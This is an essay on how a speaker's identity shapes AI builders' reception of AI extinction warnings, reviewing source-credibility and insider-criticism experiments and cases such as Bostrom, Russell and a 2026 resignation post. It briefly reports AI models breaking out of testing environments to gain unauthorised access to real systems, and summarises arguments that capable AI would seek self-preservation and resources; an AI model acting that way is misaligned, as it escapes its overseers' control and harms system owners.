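# How the identity of the messenger affects the way AI builders receive risk warnings

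## Who warned, who builds AI, and how a source affects a message

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Philosophers, activists, eminent computer scientists and employees of AI companies have all warned of it in broadly similar terms, but their warnings have been received very differently. This may be partly because of who was speaking. Social psychologists have studied how a speaker's identity affects the way listeners judge a message since the middle of the twentieth century. Their findings are particularly relevant to AI builders, the people who research, engineer or direct the development of advanced AI systems, because they could act on a warning most directly.

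In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far more intelligent than humans might destroy them. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, remembers AI in those years as "basically an abstract notion" and the people who feared it as a small, vocal group with Bostrom as their figurehead. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on the social platform X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Two days later the post had passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure that Constantin (2026) repeats in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. A 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect calls it odd that a junior researcher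 should set off a political scramble with claims that were "nothing new", and asks why his posts had such an impact.

The contrast between Bostrom's book and Coxon's post needs qualifying. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, counts Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman among Bostrom's admirers. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI the year after the book came out, so Bostrom had reached at least a few of the people who went on to build the technology, though he lacked a mass audience. The view count shows how widely Coxon's post spread, but it is little evidence of how many people it persuaded, let alone how many AI builders. Several of those who replied already agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making an AI system's goals match human intentions), put the chance of AI killing everyone within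 a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Constantin, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

### The people and the warning they share

Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, its president. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist. Journalists call him and Hinton "godfathers of AI". Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and led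 AI research at Meta for years. He thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Coxon spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic.

All of these people except LeCun share the core claim that a system much more capable than humans, pursuing goals that leave out human welfare, could escape anyone's control and kill people without malice. Bostrom's example was a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips.

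They disagree about the odds, the timing and the remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares put their estimate in their title. Coxon gave about 10 per cent by the end of the decade, and O'Connell reports that Amodei publicly agreed with that assessment. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Coxon told the news agency AFP that only political action would slow the companies down. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon says that people there understand the stakes and race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

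### Source credibility

A social psychology textbook from Macmillan defines a credible source as one the audience perceives as both expert and trustworthy. Expertise is being in a position to know, and trustworthiness is being willing to tell the truth as one sees it. Listeners may credit a speaker with one but not the other. For example, a buyer may believe that a car dealer knows everything about the car but not trust the dealer to be truthful about it.

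Press reaction to Coxon depended on both. An editorial in the South African newspaper The Citizen granted that it would be easy to dismiss him as "an alarmist or a loony", but took him seriously because he had worked inside the industry. The essay in Prospect gave him very little authority for the same career, calling him a "foot soldier" and objecting that commentators hardly asked why the makers of a technology should know best where it leads. Coxon argued for his own trustworthiness, telling Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

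Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic test of whether a message's source changes minds, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They wrote short articles on four topics disputed at the time: whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, with equal numbers of facts. They then put different names at the end of identical texts. Some students read about submarines under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7 per cent of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1.3 per cent had rated trustworthy.

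The students were undergraduates in a Yale history course. They had given their opinions five days earlier in what looked like an unrelated national survey, and they answered again right after reading and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions and read four articles each, which gives 122 readings under a trusted name and 122 under a distrusted one. The study measured net change, which is the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article minus the percentage in which it moved away.

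| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the facts, straight after | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net opinion change, straight after | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further net change over four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |

Hovland and Weiss found that readers learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources but were less persuaded by the distrusted ones. They described the attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". An AI researcher who can recite Bostrom's argument accurately may therefore still discount it because it comes from Bostrom.

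The averages cover a good deal of variation between topics. On atomic submarines, Oppenheimer's name produced a net shift of 36 per cent and *Pravda*'s produced none. On cinemas the order reversed, and a film-gossip columnist moved slightly more readers (16.7 per cent) than *Fortune* magazine did (12.9 per cent). The paper does not explain the reversal. With about thirty readers in each group it may be noise, though students might also have thought a gossip columnist knew about cinemas.

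After four weeks the gap had gone. The net change (the first shift plus the later drift) was roughly 12 per cent for trusted sources and 14 per cent for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss explain this "sleeper effect" by proposing that readers remember the content but stop spontaneously connecting it with its author, and so lose their reason for rejecting it. The evidence for a real rise on the distrusted side is weaker than the name suggests, because their significance test compares the two drifts with each other and does not test the 7.4-point rise by itself. They also doubted that the effect would appear where a speaker and a position are so closely linked that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind, as seems to be the case with Yudkowsky and AI extinction.

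The experiment has two further limits as evidence about AI warnings. It had no neutral source, so its results don't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. The same doubt applies to any claim that insiders gain a hearing or that outsiders lose one. The students also read every article they were given, whereas on X or in a bookshop people choose what to read partly by its source. The messenger's effect on public attention could therefore be much larger than the effect on persuasion measured in the laboratory.

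### Why experts are an unusual audience

According to the two leading theories of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, people who have the ability and motivation to think an issue through judge a message by the quality of its arguments, while people who lack either rely on simpler cues, such as the speaker's reputation or what everyone else seems to think.

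Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, checked this prediction against 54 data sets from 18 reports. Each study attributed a message to a credible source for some participants and to a non-credible one for others, then measured attitudes at least twice. The prediction held only in part. Low ability or motivation increased the source's influence among people who had no prior attitude on the topic and could not form one from the message. In those conditions, the source's influence also faded quickly.

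Most newspaper readers in September 2026 could not have checked a claim about self-improving AI, so the theory roughly predicts a large source effect among them. Kumkale and colleagues treated prior knowledge, repeated exposure to the message, and a personal stake in the outcome as signs that an audience can or will think for itself. A researcher at an AI company in 2026 plausibly has all three, and probably a settled opinion too. If such researchers still respond differently depending on who is speaking, ignorance or indifference is a poor explanation.

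However, knowing how to train a neural network may not equip anyone to check an argument about machines that nobody has built. No experiment available today can settle whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. On that question, an expert may be closer to a lay reader's position than their publications suggest, and may reasonably fall back on asking who else is worried. A source's credibility can also sway people who already hold a view, as it did in a 1989 experiment by Mackie and Worth that Kumkale and colleagues cite.

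### Source derogation

Listeners can also resist an unwelcome message by lowering their opinion of the speaker instead of answering the argument, which psychologists call source derogation. Unlike ordinary low credibility, derogation is a reaction to what the speaker has just said. Yale students' distrust of *Pravda* was ordinary low credibility, because they held it before they read about submarines. Hovland and Weiss tested for derogation and found no significant change in students' trust in the sources after reading, perhaps because topics such as cinemas did not threaten them. A warning that someone's life's work may kill everyone is more threatening, and can also provoke reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a message appears to threaten.

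Answering an argument means giving a reason to think its claim is false no matter who makes it. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) sorts the people who warn about AI by their motives and places Hinton and Bengio among the "doomsayers", but it also contains one such answer. Schneier and Sanders cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that the dangers will not arrive suddenly and that people will have time to change course. Brooks may be wrong, but if he is right, his point weakens Bostrom's case as much as Hinton's. Schneier and Sanders also observe that the ideas behind some of these warnings are popular with the cryptocurrency crowd, including the disgraced billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. That popularity has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine could be controlled.

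Remarks about a speaker can be legitimate criticism. According to the summary of Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), people who work in AI have mostly made wrong predictions, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A poor forecasting record is a fair reason to discount a forecast. Citing that record becomes derogation when critics do it instead of examining the reasoning, or only for forecasts they dislike.

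### Insiders and outsiders

"Insider" can mean two things. A field insider is someone AI researchers recognise as one of their own because of their training and published work, whether or not a company employs them. A company insider is a current or recent employee or executive of a company that builds advanced AI. Hinton was both until he left Google, and he remains a field insider. Coxon was a company insider, but it is less clear that three years of pretraining research made him a field insider. An outsider is someone who warns about AI but whom AI builders do not count as a member of their field, such as the philosopher Bostrom.

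Whether Yudkowsky counts as an insider or an outsider depends on who is judging. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) lists him among "those within the industry" who had long called for oversight. People who work on AI alignment see him as close to a founder of their field. Machine learning researchers who judge people by degrees and conference papers consider him an outsider, because he is a self-taught writer whose institute has never trained a leading model.

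These labels matter because belonging to the group can make a person's warning better or worse received. People take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider (the intergroup sensitivity effect), but they also judge a deviant member more harshly than a similar outsider (the black sheep effect).

### What else changed between one warning and the next

According to an open textbook from eCampusOntario, Carl Hovland's research programme at Yale divided persuasion into who says what to whom. Between 2014 and 2026, the people warning about AI, their warnings and their audience all changed, and so did the world the warnings described. Anyone who claims that the messenger's identity affected how AI builders received the warnings has to answer four rival explanations.

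Warnings from different messengers may differ in content. Bostrom offered a chain of reasoning about machines that might exist one day, and a reader could test each step without knowing who wrote it. Coxon gave a date, accused two companies by name and reported what his colleagues believed. That report is testimony, which Bostrom could not have given with any authority in 2014. It is hard to separate the messenger from the message here, because an employee's report of what employees think is new information, and its value comes from where he worked.

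Wording may matter even when the claim is the same. A post on X that says "gambling with our lives" takes less effort to read than a philosophical book, and it frightens readers faster than a thought experiment about paperclips.

New evidence may have emerged. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The break-outs gave Coxon a real incident to point to, which Bostrom did not have in 2014. They did not confirm the core claim, since both Coxon and Hubinger said that present models pose no threat of extinction.

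AI may have become capable enough that a warning that sounded like science fiction in 2014 sounded like a forecast in 2026, whoever gave it. This is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since capability rose through the whole period. But a particular finding can explain only the reactions that came after it. METR, an independent research firm, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). METR published that estimate in early November, too late to explain anyone's reaction to Coxon in September.

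Hovland and Weiss controlled for such rival explanations by presenting the same text under different names. Public warnings about AI don't allow that kind of control, and the nearest substitute is to compare warnings that are close in time and substance. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, about a year before Coxon's post, so comparing those two avoids most of the twelve-year gap that spoils the comparison with Bostrom, although the summer's break-outs still fall between them.

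## Experiments on criticism from insiders and outsiders

Hovland and Weiss compared speakers whom readers trusted with speakers they did not. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, instead varied whether the speaker belonged to the group being criticized. They gave Australians a script of a person making negative or positive remarks about Australia, and told them the speaker was from either Australia or another country. Readers tolerated the criticism surprisingly well from a fellow Australian but reacted defensively when it came from a foreigner, a pattern called the intergroup sensitivity effect. A second experiment found the same pattern among university students reading criticism of university students.

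Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, note that Hornsey's readers were equally open to praise from insiders and outsiders, so a general dislike of foreigners cannot explain their different reactions to criticism. The scripts also differed slightly, with insiders saying "our" where outsiders said "your". Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) kept this wording when they copied the design in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*. Part of the effect may therefore come from the pronoun, although a real insider would naturally say "our" too.

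The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) describes an experiment in which Australians read an interview where the speaker called Australians racist toward Aborigines, intolerant of Asians and uncultured. Most readers agreed when the speaker was Australian, and only 5 per cent strongly disagreed. When the speaker was English, few agreed and half strongly disagreed. Readers also found the English critic less likable.

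### Motive and experience

*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether readers were more defensive toward foreign critics of Australia because foreigners presumably know the country less well than Australians do. The experiment varied how much experience the foreign critic had of Australia. Readers were as defensive toward a foreigner who had lived and worked there for several years as toward one who had never visited. Whether readers thought the speaker meant the criticism to be constructive statistically accounted for the gap between Australian and foreign critics. They assumed that an Australian wanted the country to do better and that a foreigner wanted to disparage it.

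Experience did matter for insiders. In their third experiment, Hornsey and Imani found that an Australian critic who lacked experience of Australia could lose favour. Liang and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which members of an organisation resisted criticism from a newcomer more than the same criticism from a long-serving colleague, because they doubted the newcomer's attachment to the group. On that evidence, Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic would have had more reason to discount him, after four months there, than to discount a founder.

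Later work complicates the claim that only motive matters. Adelman and Verkuyten found that readers rated outside critics as less constructive and less well informed than insiders, and that the two ratings together accounted for the whole difference in how much readers agreed with the two groups. This need not contradict Hornsey and Imani, who told readers about the foreigner's actual experience. Adelman and Verkuyten asked how informed the critic seemed, and people may assume that an outsider is ignorant. Such analyses are also weak evidence about causes. As Liang and colleagues point out, the same numbers would appear if people disliked the criticism first and then decided its author was ill-informed.

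### Whether a good argument rescues an outside critic

Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, compared four models of how argument quality might change people's responses to inside and outside critics of their group. They concluded that people reject outside critics regardless of how good the arguments are. This suggests that people don't reject outsiders only because they suspect their arguments are poor.

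Of all the experiments on group criticism, this one comes closest to testing whether people judge the messenger instead of the argument. Its result fits poorly with the two leading theories of persuasion, which predict that able and motivated listeners will judge a message by its arguments. If the result carried over to AI, Bostrom could not have won over hostile researchers by making *Superintelligence* more rigorous.

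One study is limited support for that conclusion, and arguments about a group's character may be a special case. A reader who dislikes the claim that Australians are racist can always find a counterexample and feel that it refutes the critic. An argument with explicit technical steps is harder to dismiss this way, because the reader has to say which step fails. Researchers who care about being right might feel obliged to do so even for someone they dislike.

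### What people do to outside critics

Most of the early evidence came from questionnaires, where people could answer irritably without giving anything up. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre tested whether people would give something up to answer an outsider. In their first experiment, 118 students at the University of Wyoming read a comment saying that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity. Half believed that a fellow student had written it, and half believed that the writer was a student at Colorado State, a nearby rival. The students then had five minutes to divide between writing a reply and solving anagrams.

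Students who thought the critic was an outsider from Colorado spent an average of 129 seconds on their reply, compared with 90 seconds for those who thought the critic was an insider. They also solved fewer anagrams, averaging 3.7 rather than 5.2. Both groups disagreed with the comment about equally, but 21 per cent of those answering the outsider attacked the critic personally, for example by calling them close-minded, compared with 3 per cent of those answering the insider.

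Four more experiments gave weaker and less consistent results. When each solved anagram earned a ticket in a lottery for a $30 voucher, the difference in writing time disappeared, although students still attacked the outsider more often. Thürmer and colleagues pooled all five experiments and found that the critic's identity had a modest effect on agreement (d = 0.22) and a larger one on personal attacks (d = 0.50). Here d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

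These results look a good deal like source derogation, because the students judged the claim almost the same way whoever made it but directed their hostility at the outsider. The largest difference in the series was in how they judged motives. In an experiment with 153 students in Germany, readers of a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant rated it much less constructive when they thought an American had written it (2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for a European author, d = 1.38).

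Thürmer and McCrea (2018) found that people will also pay to punish outside critics. Across the five experiments in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, with 787 participants, group members spent money to penalise critical comments from outsiders and gave up earnings in a bargaining game by rejecting the critics' offers. In a summary of their work, they add that neutral comments from outsiders drew no such punishment.

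### Defensiveness or a social norm

Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, describe the classic studies as "largely underpowered", meaning they had too few participants to measure the effect reliably. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the early figures, including the Australian percentages, may overstate the effect.

The effect has held up better than its first explanation. Thürmer and McCrea cite two registered reports, with 1,459 and 828 participants, that confirm it. *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful replication of the 2018 experiments, but the same two psychologists carried it out. British, Dutch and Swiss teams have independently found similar patterns with other groups and designs.

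Hornsey proposed that people defend a group they belong to because it is part of how they see themselves. If so, people outside the group should not mind who criticises it. But Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, found that British participants also preferred criticism of Australians to come from an Australian. They too were responding to the speaker's apparent motives, not the speaker's experience. In a third study, people said explicitly that criticising one's own group is more acceptable than criticising someone else's.

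Adelman and Verkuyten told 808 Dutch adults about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster reading either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". The man was either Johan Kok, a typical Dutch name, or Yusuf Hamdi, a Middle Eastern one. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the poster blaming the Dutch averaged 3.75 when Kok had put it up and 2.92 when Hamdi had, which is the usual preference for criticism from insiders. But agreement with Kok averaged only 2.96 when he blamed refugees. If participants had simply been favouring their own side, they should have agreed with him there as well. Two further experiments, with 404 and 369 people, gave similar but somewhat uneven results.

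The 2021 experiment tested the two explanations against each other, and Thürmer and McCrea expected the results to favour defensiveness. They predicted that bystanders might express disapproval on a questionnaire, but that only people whose own group was criticised would give something up to respond. Instead, bystanders preferred inside critics even more strongly than members of the criticised group did, both in what they said and in what they did. This supports the idea of a social norm against criticising other people's groups.

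The Dutch results also fit a third reading. Someone who blames his own side is less likely to be acting out of prejudice, so even a reader with no loyalty to either side and no interest in etiquette could reasonably give him more credit. The experiments so far do not show whether readers are making this inference or following a norm. The University of Salzburg's *ISEai FWF Project* is still investigating the motives. It names group protection and the suspicion of malicious intentions as candidates, and aims to establish "solid evidence of causality".

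If bystanders share the preference for criticism from insiders, a newspaper reader or a senator would be more willing to hear criticism of Anthropic from a former employee than from a philosopher, even with no attachment to the company. This could explain part of the public response to Coxon, regardless of how AI builders received him.

### When insiders lose their advantage

Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, found that inside critics lose their advantage over outsiders when people feel that their group is under threat. People also grow more suspicious of the insider's motives for criticising them. Thürmer and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which a high threat removed or reversed the insider's advantage.

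Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that members who had previously broken the group's norms were received less well when they criticised it than members who had kept them, a pattern close to the black sheep effect.

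These findings suggest that whether a company insider gets a better hearing depends on the conditions. Most of them favour an engineer who raises a concern in an internal meeting at a secure company. Few favoured Coxon, who had resigned and was addressing the public on X at a time when the companies were already explaining how their models had broken into other people's computers. His colleagues might well have treated him no better than an outsider. If they did treat him better, the intergroup sensitivity effect alone would not explain why.

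Outsiders sometimes get a better reception than the basic effect implies. *Who says we are bad people* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism when ignoring it might make others think badly of them. An AI company watched by customers and regulators may therefore act on an outsider's complaint even if its researchers privately resent it.

### What softens the reaction

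Liang and colleagues summarise a 2008 study by Hornsey's group that tested ways for outsiders to phrase criticism. Pairing the criticism with praise for another aspect of the group helped, as did admitting that the critic's own group had a similar problem. Restricting the criticism to some members of the group did not help. In other studies they review, outside critics did better when they used concrete terms ("Italians talk loudly" instead of "Italians are noisy") or spoke as members of a larger group that included both sides.

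In *They Have a Point*, Ireland, Turner and colleagues retested the two techniques that had worked, with 827 European, African and Latino Americans reading criticism of their own racial group. Praise reduced the effect among European and Latino Americans but not among African Americans. Admitting a fault in the critic's own group did not reduce it in any of the three groups. Contrary to earlier research, the critic's race made no difference to whether participants said they would change their behaviour. Someone who resents a warning from an outsider may therefore still act on it.

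Other remedies change the listener's state of mind or the subject of the criticism. Adelman and Dasgupta found that reminding people of the value of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive, even under threat. Thürmer and colleagues had students first write about a value that mattered to their university. This seemed to free them from the need to spend time answering an outside critic, but they still disagreed with outside critics and attacked them. The effect on time spent was clear in one experiment but not in the next. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021) compared criticism of people's competence with criticism of their morality, and suggest that criticizing competence may provoke less defensiveness, even when the critic is an outsider. A critic following that advice would tell a laboratory that its safety tests miss certain failures, without accusing its staff of gambling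 with other people's lives.

### Merging companies

Two online experiments by Liang and colleagues come closest to the setting of a technology firm, because they involve a company rather than a nation or university. Liang and colleagues asked people to imagine working for a retailer called Sun Group that had just bought a smaller firm, Moon Group. In the scenario, a colleague named Alex says during a coffee break that the workplace culture is bad and the leadership could be better. Alex comes from Sun in one version and from Moon in the other.

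Among 452 participants, criticism from the Moon employee provoked a more negative reaction than criticism from the Sun employee (3.49 against 2.71 on a five-point scale). Participants also thought the Moon employee cared less about the company and had less right to comment. Yet they regarded both versions of Alex as members of their organisation, with average ratings above 4 out of 5.

In a second experiment, with 587 people, some were told that the chief executive had announced the company bought Moon to learn from it. The announcement did not reduce the effect, but the effect was less than half as large in this experiment as in the first. Liang and colleagues also disclose an earlier attempt, which they left out of the paper because many participants failed the comprehension check and the results were inconclusive. The participants were only imagining these jobs. Someone who has spent five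 years at a real firm may react more strongly, or may know Alex well enough not to care where he used to work.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Insider's advantage (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and Verkuyten | 808, 404 and 369 Dutch adults | Agreement with the criticism | 0.36, 0.26, 0.35 |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Students, five experiments pooled | Agreement with the criticism | 0.22 |
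| Thürmer and colleagues | Students, five experiments pooled | Avoiding personal attack | 0.50 |
| Liang and colleagues | 452 and 587 online workers | Milder reaction to the criticism | 0.71, 0.28 |

### From these groups to AI builders

The effects on agreement are small. Assuming that opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.22 means that a random reader of the insider's version would agree more than a random reader of the outsider's version about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. If AI builders behave like these participants, replacing Bostrom with an insider would have changed few minds about whether AI might kill everyone, though it would have had more effect on how politely they discussed the messenger. However, most of the participants were students, online workers or members of survey panels, and studies of AI researchers need to be considered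 separately.

Companies and research fields have the kind of boundary that produces the effect. The merger experiments suggest that it could appear between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between the people who train models and the people who test them for safety. The same person may also be an insider to one audience and an outsider to another. A pretraining engineer, for example, might see an alignment researcher at the same company as an outsider.

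But membership of a profession is better evidence of relevant knowledge than nationality is. Being born in Australia doesn't qualify someone to judge whether Australians are racist, so ignoring a foreigner's years of residence there looks like prejudice. AI researchers earn their membership partly by learning how the systems work. When they give less weight to a philosopher's view of neural networks, they may be using group membership as a rough and fairly sensible guide to knowledge. Behaviour that counts as bias in the Australian experiments could be sound judgement here, at least on technical points.

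Bostrom's central claim was a forecast about machines, which a researcher could accept without thinking worse of any colleague. Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic understand the danger and race anyway was a criticism of the researchers themselves, and is much closer to what Hornsey's participants read. The experiments therefore predict that outsiders will be at a greater disadvantage when they accuse AI builders than when they forecast what AI will do. In practice, forecasts and accusations are hard to separate, since telling people that their work may kill everyone implies that they should stop.

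The closest match in subject matter is a 2026 paper by Thürmer, McLeod and McCrea, listed by the University of Salzburg project, on calls for climate action. Americans and Europeans rejected criticism of the West's inaction more when it came from a Chinese participant than when it came from their own region. Both groups accepted it from the other as readily as from their own. In exploratory analyses, the greater rejection of Chinese criticism appeared only among people who already believed at least moderately in climate change. By analogy, the messenger might matter most to AI builders who already take the risk seriously and least to those who, like LeCun, think the concern is misplaced.

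Catastrophic forecasts are also far more extreme than most of the criticism in these experiments. In *Shooting the Messenger to Spite the Message* (Schultz and Maddox, 2013), a Black or a white speaker gave a talk that made no claim, a mild claim or an extreme claim of racial bias. Audiences rated the Black speaker lower than the white one only when the claim was extreme. Racial bias is a different subject with its own history, but if the pattern is general, an outsider who predicts human extinction would be penalized more than one who predicts that AI will make serious mistakes.

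## Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell before 2023

If people accept warnings more readily from their peers, AI researchers should have been more receptive to Stuart Russell than to Nick Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky. All three warned of much the same danger during the same years, but only Russell had co-written the textbook from which many researchers learned the subject. He also worded his warnings differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messenger.

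### One argument from three people

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Superintelligence*, he wanted people to start work on controlling it well in advance, and illustrated his argument with the example of a machine that makes paper clips. The argument did not depend on powerful AI arriving soon. Yudkowsky had been arguing since the early 2000s that intelligence does not by itself make a machine value human life, and that its builders would have to solve that problem before they built it.

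In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short piece for the website Edge, Russell (2014) put the case in terms that AI researchers use at work. He worried about a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that serve its goal well, and dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness" as beside the point. Human values are very difficult to specify, so the machine's goal may not match them. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

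Russell also argued that an optimising system whose goal depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. For example, a machine told only to maximise a factory's output has no reason to limit how much water it takes from a river. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described Russell's argument as basically the standard one from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, framed in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". If Russell did get a better hearing, his tone may be part of the reason.

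### What AI researchers said in reply

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people.

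Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that he used it again, this time adding that hype about evil AI distracted people from job losses.

Ng's point about productive work is relevant to Bostrom's argument. If nobody can usefully study how to control a machine before knowing how it will work, starting early achieves little even if the danger is real. Ng's remarks about sentience and software that might "turn evil" don't address that argument, since Russell had explained three months earlier that consciousness was not the concern.

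Other researchers also responded to an argument, though not always the one Bostrom and Russell had made. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). Russell's argument doesn't assume that a machine has a will of its own, though it does assume enough freedom of action to gather resources.

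AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, collected several more replies in *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, though it warns of strong selection bias in such quotations. In 2018 LeCun said the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence. Bengio said the scenarios were not compatible with how people built AI at the time, though he thought it was fine for some people to study them. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, thought the danger was unlikely any time soon and said robots had got about as far as opening doors.

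Some replies focused on who was giving the warnings. Ng prefaced his with "for those of us shipping AI technology". The Marginal Revolution post noted that Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking were not AI researchers. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people such as Musk who gave these warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. He added that people in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. That is a fair reason to prefer a practitioner's forecast to Musk's, but it does not explain leaving out Russell, who had by then been giving public warnings for about three years.

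Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, complained about this kind of reply in 2015. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* argued that Brooks and the philosopher John Searle had barely engaged with the actual views of Bostrom, Russell or Hawking, and suggested that someone whose day job is testing edge-detection algorithms is tempted to see such people as naive technophobes. MIRI was defending its own cause, but Ng's remarks a month later fit the complaint quite well. None of these replies mentions Yudkowsky, whose article in Time magazine drew wide attention only in 2023, so it is harder to judge how researchers received him in this period.

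### Etzioni's survey and the rejoinder

Etzioni's dispute with Bostrom was partly about which experts to ask. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and its members replied at about twice the overall rate. Etzioni wanted to know what the wider field thought.

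In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), its only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence under his name and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 fellows who replied (41 per cent), none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

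Etzioni published these results in MIT Technology Review that September as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Russell, a prominent worrier, had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted him as someone who saw no threat. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore catastrophic risks from climate change. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about danger. More than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 per cent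 chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad.

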